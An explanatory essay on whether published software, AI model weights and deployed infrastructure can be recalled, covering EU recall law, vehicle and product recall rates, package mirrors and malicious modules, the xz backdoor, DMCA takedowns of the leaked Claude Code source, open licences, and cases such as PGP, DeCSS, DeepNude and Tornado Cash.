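# Whether published software and deployed infrastructure can be recalled

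## What it means to recall software

A carmaker that finds a fault in one of its models can write to the owners and call the cars in. A software publisher that finds a fault, or regrets publishing at all, can't recall the software this way, because everyone who downloaded the code has a full copy and the publisher usually has no list of who they are. Taking the file off a website stops new downloads from that website, but every earlier copy keeps working. This is true of a harmless game, a tool for breaking into computers, and an AI model whose files anyone can download.

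Some software is also hard to remove because banks, hospitals and phone networks run on it, and switching it off would stop them too.

How much control a maker keeps over software depends largely on the form in which it reaches people. Source code is the text programmers write and read. A compiled program is that text translated into instructions a processor can run, which are hard for a person to read but just as easy to copy. Programmers often share code as a package, a named and numbered bundle that other programmers' tools fetch automatically and build into their own products. A patch is a change that corrects a fault in a program, but it helps only on machines where somebody installs it. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, which many separately written programs follow so they can work together. Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that make an AI model work,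 and a large model has billions of them. A hosted service is software that stays on its operator's computers. Users send it requests and get answers over a network without receiving a copy of the software.

### Release, deployment, withdrawal, recall

Release means making software, code or model weights available to people outside the organisation that developed them. Deployment means putting software or a protocol into use, so that others come to depend on it. Either can happen without the other. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argue that release determines only whether something is available, while hardware, money and skill determine who can use it. By their estimate, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight specialised processors at roughly $25,000 each, even with the weights compressed to about 405 gigabytes. A file of that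 size fits on an ordinary hard drive, so many more people could store the model than could run it, and someone who could not afford the hardware in 2025 can keep the file until it gets cheaper to run.

Withdrawal means stopping further supply of something already released. Recall means getting back, disabling or deleting the copies other people already have. The publisher of a downloadable program can withdraw it alone but needs help to recall it. For a hosted service the two nearly coincide, because shutting off the servers ends both supply and use, as in the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Solaiman and colleagues count it as a benefit that a user running a model locally keeps the same version and depends on no one outside, but this also makes the model harder to recall.

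European Union law makes much the same distinction. Article 3 of the AI Act, whose current text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, defines withdrawal as any measure meant to keep an AI system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure meant to return a system that deployers already have to its provider, or aimed at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026), changed neither definition.

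The definition of recall depends on a measure's aim, so a measure that recovered nothing could still legally be a recall. The definition also covers only systems made available to deployers. The same article defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, the definition of recall therefore excludes a copy on a hobbyist's home computer.

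The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's law on the security of connected hardware and software, takes its definition of recall from an older law on product inspection, Regulation 2019/1020. There, recall means getting a product returned after it has reached the end user. The European Commission's *EU guide on the Recall process from A to Z* explains the recall of dangerous consumer goods in the same way. This definition suits a router but fits a downloaded program badly, since a user can send a program back and still have it. The AI Act's phrase about disabling use fits software better.

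The powers in the Cyber Resilience Act are broad on paper:

- A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product fails the Act's security requirements must correct the fault at once, or withdraw or recall the product as appropriate. The duty lasts for the product's support period, normally at least five years.
- A national authority that finds such a failure in a product posing a significant security risk can require correction, withdrawal or recall by a deadline, and can step in itself if the company does too little.
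- The European Commission can order withdrawal or recall across the whole Union in urgent cases where national authorities have not acted effectively. This extends to some products that comply with the Act and are dangerous all the same.

These duties and powers mostly apply from 11 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how authorities will use them on software that exists only as a download. The Act also reaches only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which leaves out a good deal of code that people publish for nothing. Other provisions in it work to keep software available. Manufacturers must leave each security update up for at least ten years, and they may run public archives of old versions provided they warn users about the risks. Lawmakers seem to have expected repair to do most of the work. (The Commission's power to order the recall of a general-purpose AI model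 comes from the AI Act.)

### How complete physical recalls are

Many faulty objects are never returned or repaired after a recall, so it would be a mistake to measure software against a perfect record. The American car is about as favourable a case as one could design, because it is large and expensive, it has a registered owner, the manufacturer must write to that owner, and the repair is free. Even so, *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the completion rate at 62.1 per cent for light vehicles that the major manufacturers recalled between 2018 and 2022, measured at the fifth quarterly report after a remedy became available. For recalls issued from 2010 to 2022, the rate is 61 per cent, ranging from 52 per cent for those issued in 2015 to 69 per cent for those issued in 2022.

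The method makes the average completion rate look slightly better than it is, because NHTSA leaves exported, stolen and scrapped cars out of the total and cannot check the numbers that manufacturers send in. Completion rates also vary widely. When the oldest car in a recall was no more than three years old, owners had about 84 per cent of the vehicles fixed. Completion was roughly 80 per cent when owners heard of an available remedy within 60 days and roughly 50 per cent when they waited a year. NHTSA attributes the effect of age to older cars changing hands and their owners no longer taking them to the dealers who would do the work, which means the manufacturer loses track of them.

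Manufacturers can raise the repair rate with more effort. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by the US Congress's auditors, describes the recall of Takata air bags, which had killed 27 people in the United States. Manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly, offered loan cars and sent out mobile repair teams. They repaired almost 80 per cent of the cars, leaving the defective air bags in roughly a fifth. GAO notes that federal law does not require owners to get recall repairs.

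Recalls of smaller goods are less successful once the goods have been sold. Williams's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65 per cent across 865 closed cases at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). That rate includes stock still held by manufacturers and retailers, which is easy to find. Kids In Danger's *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed in the Children's Product Recall* (2024) covers only children's products already with consumers and reports that 22 per cent had been successfully recalled. Because the samples differ, the gap between the two rates doesn't cleanly measure how much harder recalls become after sale, but it is consistent with unsold stock being easier to withdraw than sold goods are to recover.

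The low correction rate probably makes recalls look less effective than they are. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* points out that a parent who hears about a dangerous toy from a fast-food meal may throw it away, which removes the hazard but isn't counted in the correction rate. Still, a 2018 workshop report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes consumer response to recalls as generally low in most jurisdictions.

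In CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), staff describe direct notice, meaning a letter, email or call to a known buyer, as their most effective recall method. Publishers of free downloads can seldom give such notice because they seldom know who the recipients are.

These recalls are also mostly repairs. The CPSC counts any repair, replacement or refund programme as a recall, and dealers fix most recalled cars by replacing a part. The closest software equivalent is a patch. A completion rate of 62 per cent is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how many people will fix a faulty product when asked, but a poor estimate of how many would delete a file they wanted to keep.

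### Persistence of copies and persistence of use

Persistence of copies means that a release is permanent because nobody can find and delete every copy. For example, a student might publish a password-guessing program one evening and delete the page the next morning. By then, forty people may have downloaded it, and one of them may have posted it elsewhere. To undo the release, the student would have to identify all forty people, persuade each of them to delete the file, and trust that they had done so.

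When a manufacturer repairs 62 per cent of its faulty cars, the danger falls roughly in proportion, because an unrepaired car cannot be used to make more. But anyone with one surviving copy of a file can make as many more as they like. If *n* people hold the file and each independently deletes it with probability *c*, the chance that every copy disappears is *c*ⁿ. With ten holders and *c* at 62 per cent, that chance is below 1 per cent. With a thousand holders and *c* at 99.9 per cent, far above any of the recall figures, it is about 37 per cent, so at least one copy is still more likely than not to survive.

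The model is crude, because a copy on a forgotten disk harms nobody, and a file that is hard to find will reach fewer people than one on a popular site. Partial removal can therefore be worthwhile, even though it only makes the software harder to find.

Persistence of use is the permanence that arises because too many people depend on a thing for it to be switched off. Email servers, for example, exchange messages using a protocol that dates from the early 1980s. The servers are easy to find, and any operator could turn its own off, but it would then stop receiving mail. A better protocol would not help that operator much until its correspondents had adopted it too, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The obstacle is the installed base, meaning all the machines and organisations now using a given version or protocol. Replacing one protocol, algorithm or version with another across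 that base is called migration, and it is slow.

A hosted service can be permanent in practice because others depend on it, even though its operator holds the only copy. If many hospitals schedule their operations through the service, shutting it down would take the operator a minute but cause a great deal of harm.

People who want software withdrawn may want to remove the publisher's own copy, everyone else's copies, or the knowledge of how it was made. Deleting the publisher's copy is trivial and at most withdraws the software. Deleting everyone else's copies is a recall in the strict sense. Even a perfect recall would leave the knowledge, because people who read the code remember the method, and people who never saw it have learned that such software can be made.

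How easily people can recreate deleted software from what they know varies a lot. A skilled reader might rewrite a short attack program from memory in an afternoon, but nobody can write out the weights of a large AI model that way, so someone who lost every copy would have to pay to train the model again. Deleting every copy, if anyone could do it, would therefore be more effective against a large model than against a short program.

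Both kinds of persistence matter when the published software is a means of attack. A program might, for example, break into one make of home router through a flaw in its login page. Once the program is circulating, nobody can delete it. But it does harm only where routers with that flaw are running, so the defenders' remaining option is to change the routers. The manufacturer writes a patch, which then has to reach every device. Some owners install it within days. Others never hear of it, have a model the manufacturer no longer supports, or cannot interrupt their business to install it. An attacker can search for the routers that remain unpatched and use the same program on them.

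At that point the defenders are running something much like a car recall. They have to reach owners one at a time, and the number of unrepaired routers shrinks slowly. The attack stays available throughout, so the danger lasts as long as unrepaired routers stay in use.

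## How published code is copied and kept

Automated systems make most copies of a published program, whether or not anyone thinks it is worth keeping. A programmer who uploads a small package may want it gone a month later because it contains a password, a dangerous flaw or an attack. By then, copies may exist in half a dozen kinds of places run by different people, and the programmer can delete the copies in only one or two of them.

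### Where the copies go

The package usually starts in a repository, a project's folder of files and the record of every change to them. Many repositories are on GitHub, a hosting site owned by Microsoft. Anyone can clone a public repository, which copies the folder and its history to their own computer, or fork it, which makes a copy on GitHub under their own account. Deleting the original leaves the clones and the public forks in place. GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?* explains that the oldest active fork then takes the original's place, and the other forks attach to it.

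The author can look up the owners of public forks and ask them to delete their copies, but has no list of the clones. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that nobody can remove data from other people's clones, and that a colleague who updates an old clone and uploads it again will restore the deleted data. The clean-up can also help people find the data, since anyone with an old clone can compare it with the new version and see what was removed. Anthropic faced the same difficulty when the source code of its programming tool Claude Code leaked.

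Most users of a package never visit its repository, because their tools fetch it from a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The registry's staff can delete a package and are easy to contact. But universities and companies also run mirrors, servers that store and distribute copies of another server's files, often to give nearby users faster downloads. A mirror's operator can delete a package too, but first has to learn that there is a reason to. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *PackageIntel* that mirrors get no formal notice when PyPI removes something. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) observed in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* that some mirroring software also copies new packages without copying later deletions. A mirror can therefore distribute a deleted package for years even though its operator never decided to keep it.

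In the programming language Go, packages are called modules and stay in their authors' repositories instead of being uploaded to a registry. By default, programmers' tools download them through a proxy that Google runs. The proxy stores a module version when someone first requests it and serves that copy afterwards, even if the author deletes the repository. Google's Go team can remove a version from the proxy, and it publishes an email address for reporting malicious ones.

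People also distribute programs inside container images. An image bundles a program with the operating-system files it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine. People usually start with a base image, often from the public library Docker Hub, and add their own files, so a bad package in the base ends up in every image built on it. Someone who builds on a base image can delete or rebuild their own image but may not know what the base contains. The base's maintainers can't easily warn them, because Docker provides no index of the images that use a given base.

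The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves web pages and Software Heritage saves public source code so that the material survives when its original site disappears. Staff at these archives could delete a copy if somebody asked, but they wouldn't do so just because the original was deleted.

The remaining copies are on laptops, company servers and backup disks, where only the owner can delete them and nobody else knows they exist. Even malware survives this way. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that security companies publish the names of the malicious packages they discover but often keep the files private because they consider them valuable.

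### Why registries refuse deletions

Registries once let authors delete their packages freely. On 22 March 2016 Azer Koçulu, a programmer who had lost a dispute with the messaging company Kik over a package name, deleted 273 of his packages from npm. One of them, left-pad, only added characters to the left of a piece of text, but thousands of projects relied on it, often without their developers knowing, because they used it through other packages. npm recorded hundreds of failures a minute as programmers' tools tried to download the missing file.

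Another programmer, Cameron Westland, published an identical replacement within ten minutes. The failures continued because Westland had numbered it 1.0.0, and some widely used packages specifically required version 0.0.3. npm's staff then restored the original 0.0.3 from a backup, which they had never done before, and the disruption ended after two and a half hours. Copies of left-pad had been available throughout, but the deletion did damage because it removed the one that everybody's tools were set to fetch.

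npm changed its rules within days. Authors could still delete a version freely in its first 24 hours, but after that they had to ask the staff, who would refuse if the deletion would break anyone else's installation. Some users responded by publishing packages that depended on every other package in the registry, so that each one had at least one dependent. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) announced their removal.

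Authors can now delete a new package within 72 hours of publishing it, provided nothing else in the registry depends on it. In January 2020 npm also began letting authors delete some older packages without asking its staff. The current rules allow this only if the package has no dependents, had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and has a single owner. Authors whose packages don't qualify can deprecate them, which leaves them available with a warning attached. Popular packages are therefore the hardest for their authors to withdraw. npm's staff can still take down malware regardless of these conditions.

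Deleting published code quickly has limited value, even where the rules allow it. In one of npm's examples of the 2016 policy, an employee accidentally publishes a private company package and deletes it within minutes, then spends the evening changing passwords, assuming somebody has already read it.

Go's designers also feared broken builds. A build turns source code and packages into a working program, and it can be repeated only if the same files remain available. The Go team's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database* says that Go's module proxy keeps releases their authors have deleted so that builds don't break. The proxy stores modules without a recognisable licence only temporarily. An author can retract a version, which stops Go's tools from choosing it automatically, but people who already depend on it can still download it.

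DeVault (2021), in *proxy.golang.org allows many Go packages to be silently broken*, objected that an author who removes a version "probably had a good reason". That complaint is fair when the version is dangerous, but if authors could remove versions from the proxy, any of them could repeat the left-pad failure, by accident or out of anger. Go also records a checksum for each version, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so that programmers' tools can detect whether the files have been swapped. This protects users against an attacker who takes over a good module, but not against a module that was malicious from the start, which the proxy also preserves.

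### How many copies have to go

The previous section's calculation for people asked to delete a file also applies to public copies at known addresses. With 100 copies and a 95 per cent chance of removing each, the chance of removing all of them is about 0.6 per cent, and on average five remain. For an even chance of removing all 100, the chance of removing each would have to be about 99.3 per cent.

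These figures hold only if each copy's removal is independent of the others. The 0.6 per cent is about right for a hundred mirrors whose operators must each hear of the recall and act on it. But if the mirrors automatically repeat every deletion made at one registry, the chance of complete removal is close to the 95 per cent chance that the registry acts. Linking the copies therefore improves the chance of complete removal far more than a little extra diligence by each operator.

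People also re-upload copies that have been removed. Suppose each public copy leads to new uploads at rate *b* and hosts remove each copy at rate *d*. The expected number of copies after time *t* is *N*₀e^((*b* − *d*)*t*), where *N*₀ is the starting number, so it grows whenever *b* exceeds *d*. If each copy leads to one re-upload every ten weeks on average and hosts take an average of twenty weeks to remove a copy, the expected number doubles about every fourteen weeks. If hosts take five weeks instead, the expected number halves about every seven weeks.

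Acting early also helps because a small population of copies can die out by chance even when *b* is larger than *d*. The probability of this is (*d*/*b*) raised to the power *N*₀, which in the first example is one half for a single copy and about one in a million for twenty. Real re-upload rates aren't constant. They fall as people lose interest, and they can jump when a removal makes the news. Redistributors, who repackage and re-upload other people's work, can also keep *b* high for years where there is demand, as there is for AI model weights.

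Neither calculation includes private copies, because nobody can count them or send their owners a request. Even if the number of public copies falls to zero, it may not stay there, because anyone with a private copy can upload it again.

### Malicious Go modules after takedown

In a takedown, the site that hosts a file or repository removes it, usually after a request or legal notice. Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, measured how effective GitHub takedowns are when the Go proxy also holds a copy. They studied an attack that began in 2025, in which someone copied legitimate Go modules, hid a command inside and republished them under new GitHub accounts. The command downloads and runs a program as soon as a programmer's software imports the module.

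They first searched GitHub by hand, partly by following the fake accounts that had endorsed known malicious repositories, and found 2,113. They then collected 12.3 million entries from the public index of everything that enters the Go proxy, covering July 2024 to July 2025. They narrowed these to 60,232 modules that shared a name with somebody else's module and first appeared since March 2025, and scanned the code of each for a disguised download command. The scanner flagged 2,297. Eight were ordinary installers, which left 2,289 malicious module versions.

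By August 2025, 1,586 of the 2,289 were no longer visible on GitHub, because either GitHub had acted or the attackers had deleted them. The proxy had served at least 1,577 of these (99.4 per cent) when Bae and Yagemann requested them in July. They had downloaded the other nine from GitHub and couldn't confirm that the proxy held them.

The order of these measurements weakens the 99.4 per cent figure. The researchers queried the proxy in July, checked GitHub in August, and did not systematically query the proxy again. The figure therefore counts repositories that were still up in July and gone in August, although nobody checked whether the proxy still served those modules after the repositories had gone. Better evidence comes from 74 of the 390 modules found in both searches. These were already gone from GitHub in June, and the proxy served all of them in July. Most of the others probably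 stayed available too, but this is inferred from how the proxy works.

The study covers one attack and one public proxy, and it doesn't measure how many programmers installed the modules. Of the 2,113 repositories found in the manual search, 1,723 had no match among the malicious versions from the proxy. The proxy stores only what someone requests, so for many of these repositories, GitHub may have held the only copy outside private disks. If so, deleting the repository would have ended public supply.

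A defender who looked only at GitHub would have missed most of the problem, though. The manual search had missed 1,899 of the 2,289 versions in the proxy. After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories that were still live, and the Go team remediated 1,377 module versions, about 60 per cent of those identified. Bae and Yagemann report no remedy for the other 912.

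### Python mirrors and the xz images

An earlier result from Python points the same way. Guo and colleagues studied 861 malicious PyPI packages with download records. For 622 of them (72.34 per cent), the time from discovery to the last recorded download was longer than the time from release to discovery. *PackageIntel*, which has the same lead author, later misdescribed this figure as the share of packages still on mirrors. A package discovered after one day and last downloaded three days later would count towards the figure, whether or not any mirror still held it. Some of the late downloads must also have come from researchers and automatic scanners rather than victims.

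The same study found 1,661 of 2,035 malicious packages on the mirror run by Tsinghua University in Beijing. That share probably overstates how much mirrors retain. The researchers searched four mirrors, including Tsinghua's, for packages that PyPI had already deleted, so packages that no mirror had kept were less likely to enter the sample.

Zhou and colleagues started from a list of 23,730 known malicious packages and searched 23 mirrors of three registries for any they didn't have, but still could not obtain more than 60 per cent. One possible reason they give is that registry staff often delete a package before the mirrors next synchronise, so the mirrors never copy it. Fast action at the registry can evidently stop the copying early, at least for packages that few people have noticed.

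A bad package can spread into container images. In March 2024 programmers discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression package used across the Linux operating system. The backdoor gave whoever held a secret key access to affected machines through their remote-login service. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had inserted it after spending two years earning the project's trust. By the time programmers found the backdoor, Debian, a major free version of Linux, had included the package in its development releases, and images built from those releases went onto Docker Hub.

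More than a year later, *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, reported 12 Debian images on Docker Hub that still contained the backdoor. Images that other people had built on these brought the total to more than 35. The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories, and Binarly checked a list it compiled by hand, looked only at images based on Debian, and didn't search for further images built on the ones it found.

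Binarly filed a report on Debian's bug tracker, *Docker Hub Debian image contains CVE-2024-3094 backdoor* (Haruyama, 2025), asking Debian to remove the images. The team that received it replied within 15 minutes that it did not maintain those images and named the group that did. That group decided to leave them up. It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* quotes the group's maintainer, Tianon Gravi, as calling the routes of attack "wafer thin". Gravi added that the images were very old and came from development builds that nobody should have used for real work even when they were new.

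Binarly partly agreed, since an attacker needs the secret key and a network connection to a container running the remote-login service, but it objected to leaving a known backdoor where anyone could download it. The maintainers' argument is convincing for most of Debian's own images, because their names include a March 2024 date and a user would have to request that old build specifically. It is less convincing for the images built on top of them. Binarly's list marks four of those as the latest version in their repositories, so a user who requested the newest image would have received the backdoor. Deleting Debian's images would not have fixed those four, because their own maintainers had to rebuild them.

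### When the distributor is told

Removal has worked best where one distributor supplies most users and somebody tells it what to remove. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a Go module that imitated BoltDB, a widely used database. In November 2021 the attacker got the proxy to store a backdoored version of the module, then replaced the code on GitHub with a harmless version. The proxy kept serving the backdoored version for more than three years, and people who inspected the code on GitHub could not see the backdoor.

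Boychenko's company, Socket, published the discovery on 4 February 2025. By 7 February the module was gone from both the proxy and GitHub, according to a Google spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *A cracked malicious version of a Go package lay undetected online*. Nearly all the delay was in discovering the module, and the same seems true of the 1,377 versions the Go team dealt with after Bae and Yagemann's report.

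Removing a package from mirrors requires contacting each operator separately. By May 2024, Guo and colleagues had found more than 1,000 malicious packages on five PyPI mirrors, including 781 on Tsinghua's. They had reported the packages to the five operators, three of whom confirmed the reports. PyPI had already deleted these packages from its own site, but users could still download them from the mirrors.

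Even a distributor that acts quickly can remove software only from its own servers. When attackers planted compromised images of the security scanner Trivy on Docker Hub in March 2026, Docker and Trivy's developer, Aqua, removed them within days. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* advised people who had already downloaded one to stop using it and replace their passwords and keys. Similarly, a module that Google removes from the Go proxy may still be available from Goproxy.cn, a separate proxy that also keeps modules after their authors delete them. Someone has to ask Goproxy.cn's operators to remove it too.

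## What takedowns, court orders and sanctions achieve

The mirror operators in the previous section had no particular wish to keep malicious packages. Removal is harder when people value their copies because they enjoy the program, earn money with it or object to being told to delete it. A publisher or government then has to compel somebody to remove copies, and companies that host copies are much easier to compel than people who keep their own.

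### How a copyright notice works

The usual tool is a notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The Act protects a website from owing damages for infringing material its users upload, if the site promptly removes the material when the copyright owner complains. Those damages could reach $150,000 for a single claim, according to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* notes that a host never has to comply with a notice, but one that refuses may lose its protection. Hosts don't have to look for copies themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, so the owner has to find them.

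To have material removed from GitHub, a copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the copies that infringe it. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but leaves the two parties to settle whether the claim is valid. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables the repository quickly. If it covers only some files, the user first gets about one business day to remove them. A user who thinks the notice is mistaken can send a counter-notice, and GitHub must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court.

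A takedown notice doesn't affect a copy on somebody's laptop. The law protects online services from liability if they remove material when notified, but a private holder runs no service, so this incentive doesn't apply. The copyright owner can still sue, but must first identify each person who has a copy.

The procedure also covers only copyright complaints. A hospital that wants an attack program taken offline cannot use it, because the hospital doesn't own the program. It would have to ask the host to enforce its own rules against malware.

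Forks complicate takedowns because their owners may have changed the code. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) announced that copyright owners would have to name each fork they wanted removed. GitHub's current policy allows an exception when a repository and its forks total more than 100 repositories. If the copyright owner swears, based on a representative number of the forks, that all or most of them infringe, GitHub may disable the repository and all its forks.

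Large networks probably account for much of GitHub's removal total. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* counts 2,661 notices in 2025 affecting 47,228 repositories, or about 18 per notice. GitHub disabled nearly half of those repositories in two months. The same article describes a US Supreme Court ruling, Cox v. Sony, that makes it harder to hold service providers liable for their users' infringement, so hosts face somewhat less legal risk if they refuse a doubtful notice.

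### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is a program that lets programmers direct Anthropic's AI models to write and edit software. Anthropic distributes it through npm as compressed code that is hard to read. On 31 March 2026 the company published version 2.1.88 with a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code back to the original text. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) reports that the archive contained about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines. It did not include the weights of Anthropic's models.

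Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the discovery on X, and copies appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data. Fortune (2026) describes a similar mistake in February 2025, when Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source and then took the public code down. The following month, GitHub disabled a network of 438 repositories in response to a notice from Anthropic (GitHub, 2025).

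This time Anthropic removed version 2.1.88 from npm, which stopped the original supply, and sent GitHub a notice naming one repository and nearly a hundred forks. Anthropic also stated in the notice that most of the forks infringed as much as the parent. GitHub therefore applied its rule for large networks and disabled the "entire network of 8.1K repositories", according to its published note, which APH Networks quotes in *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

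Many of those repositories contained no leaked code. Programmers who had legitimately forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository also received takedown notices. One developer, known as Theo, had changed only a file of instructions for the tool, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Most likely, someone had put the leaked code in a fork of the public repository, which placed it in the same network as the legitimate forks.

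Anthropic partly retracted the notice, limiting it to one repository and 96 forks. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* quotes Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, blaming "a communication mistake". *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) says the correction came within hours and allowed the other repositories to return. The final list was about 1.2 per cent of what GitHub had disabled, though some of the forks left off it may also have contained leaked code.

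The GitHub network also does not show how far the code had spread. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks before the removal, about five times the size of the network, but does not explain the count. Gregg and Koustenis (2026) note in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* that the notices could not reach private channels or decentralised sites outside the United States.

### Rewriting what a notice can remove

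A version of Claude Code that, according to its makers, contained none of Anthropic's text also stayed online after the notices. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to rewrite the program's core in another language, Python, and published the result as claw-code. The aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted on Slashdot (2026). More than 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked the project within a day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* also describes rewrites in different languages that stayed available during the takedowns.

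Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does. Companies have long used this distinction to copy a competitor's product legally, through a method called a clean room. One team studies the original and describes its functions. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. Phoenix Technologies did this in 1984 with the software that starts an IBM personal computer.

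Jin's rewrite doesn't fit that method, because the AI system received the leaked code itself. Changing the programming language isn't a complete defence, since US courts also compare a program's structure and organisation. Jenkins thinks the rewrite is probably a derivative work, meaning an adaptation that needs the owner's permission. Gregg and Koustenis consider the question open because no court had ruled on an AI rewrite of this kind by April 2026.

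Anthropic's own copyright claim also has a weakness, because US law gives no copyright to work that an AI system produces without enough human authorship, and Anthropic's lead engineer had said that the tool wrote all of his recent contributions. A lawsuit over claw-code might have put Anthropic's rights in the original at risk. Gregg and Koustenis knew of no suit by 8 April, and Jenkins found the rewrite still online on 30 April. Anthropic might also have a trade-secret claim, which depends on whether it took reasonable steps to protect the code, not on how similar the two texts are.

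The rewrite makes recall less useful for ordinary software. Jin reproduced the core architecture overnight, though not all 512,000 lines. Such work used to take a team months. Even if Anthropic had deleted every copy of the original the next morning, much of the design would have survived in the new program.

### Why licences seldom help

Anthropic could send notices because it had never given anyone permission to copy the leaked source. Authors who publish under an open licence have given that permission, and many cannot take it back. The widely used Apache License 2.0 grants everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, change and redistribute the work, provided they keep its notices and meet a few other conditions. An author can delete the original repository, but anyone who later uploads a compliant copy does not infringe the copyright. Microsoft therefore had no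 copyright claim against people who kept sharing the weights of WizardLM-2, an AI model it had released under Apache 2.0 and then withdrawn.

The licence lets the author publish later versions on different terms. It also ends the patent rights it grants to a user if that user sues over patents in the work. Neither provision lets the author recall copies already distributed.

Other licences end when the user breaks them. Version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which requires people who distribute modified programs to share their source code, ends automatically when someone breaks its terms. Anyone who received a copy from the violator keeps their own rights as long as they comply. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, Meta can end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and that user must then delete the model.

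Such terms are useful against a company with a known address and something to lose, but do little against an anonymous criminal who is already breaking more serious laws. Even when a company breaches them, the author has to discover the breach, and a model running on a private server gives few outward signs of one. AI rewriting may weaken these terms further. Willison reproduces a dispute in which a maintainer argued that a complete rewrite had freed an old library from its licence, while a critic replied that long exposure to the original made this impossible.

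### PGP, DeCSS and DeepNude

US export controls failed to keep PGP, a program for encrypting email, inside the country. Phil Zimmermann released it in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. US law at the time classed strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence, and investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years before prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the source code as a book, which people could ship abroad like any other book because the export rules restricted code on a disk but not on paper. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

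A court order probably increased the number of copies of DeCSS, a short program released in 1999 that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios won an injunction in New York in January 2000 against several people who had posted it, including the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. The magazine took the program off its site but linked to copies elsewhere and encouraged readers to make more. Supporters printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem. By August, when the court also banned the magazine's links, hundreds of sites had the program. DeCSS was spreading before the first order, so nobody can say how many of those copies the orders caused.

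DeepNude, a program that used AI to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, kept circulating after its creator withdrew it. The anonymous creator took it down in June 2019, a day after the news site Motherboard reported on it, saying that too many people would misuse it and acknowledging that some copies would still circulate. Within weeks, GitHub was removing repositories of the code. In 2020 the security company Sensity described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that ran on an open-source version of DeepNude. People had used the bot to make and publicly share fake nudes of about 100,000 women.

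### Tornado Cash

In each of these cases, people had to keep their own copies or run their own sites. Tornado Cash needed neither because its core ran on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers that keep a shared record of payments. The record can also store programs, called smart contracts, which the whole network runs whenever somebody sends them a transaction. Tornado Cash's contracts mixed cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A user paid a fixed amount into a shared pool, waited, and withdrew the same amount to a new address with a mathematical proof that showed they had made one of the deposits but not which one.

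The developers of a smart contract often keep a key that lets them change it. Tornado Cash's developers gave up theirs for the main pools in May 2020, after which no one could alter or delete those contracts. To stop the contracts, a court would have had to shut down Ethereum or persuade most of its operators to ignore transactions that used them.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the service's smart contracts. GitHub suspended the project's repositories and its developers' accounts, and the main website went offline. The contracts kept running, and anyone with the right software could still use them, but the money entering the service fell by 68 per cent in the 30 days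 after the sanctions, according to the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign persons, and the court held that an immutable smart contract is not property because nobody can own it or exclude others from using it. The court also noted that the sanctions had not stopped North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Congress could change the wording of the statute on which the decision rests, but that would not give anyone a way to switch the contracts off.

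Prosecutors could still pursue the people who built the service, but the convictions did not affect the contracts. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024, and a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, on one of three charges in 2025.

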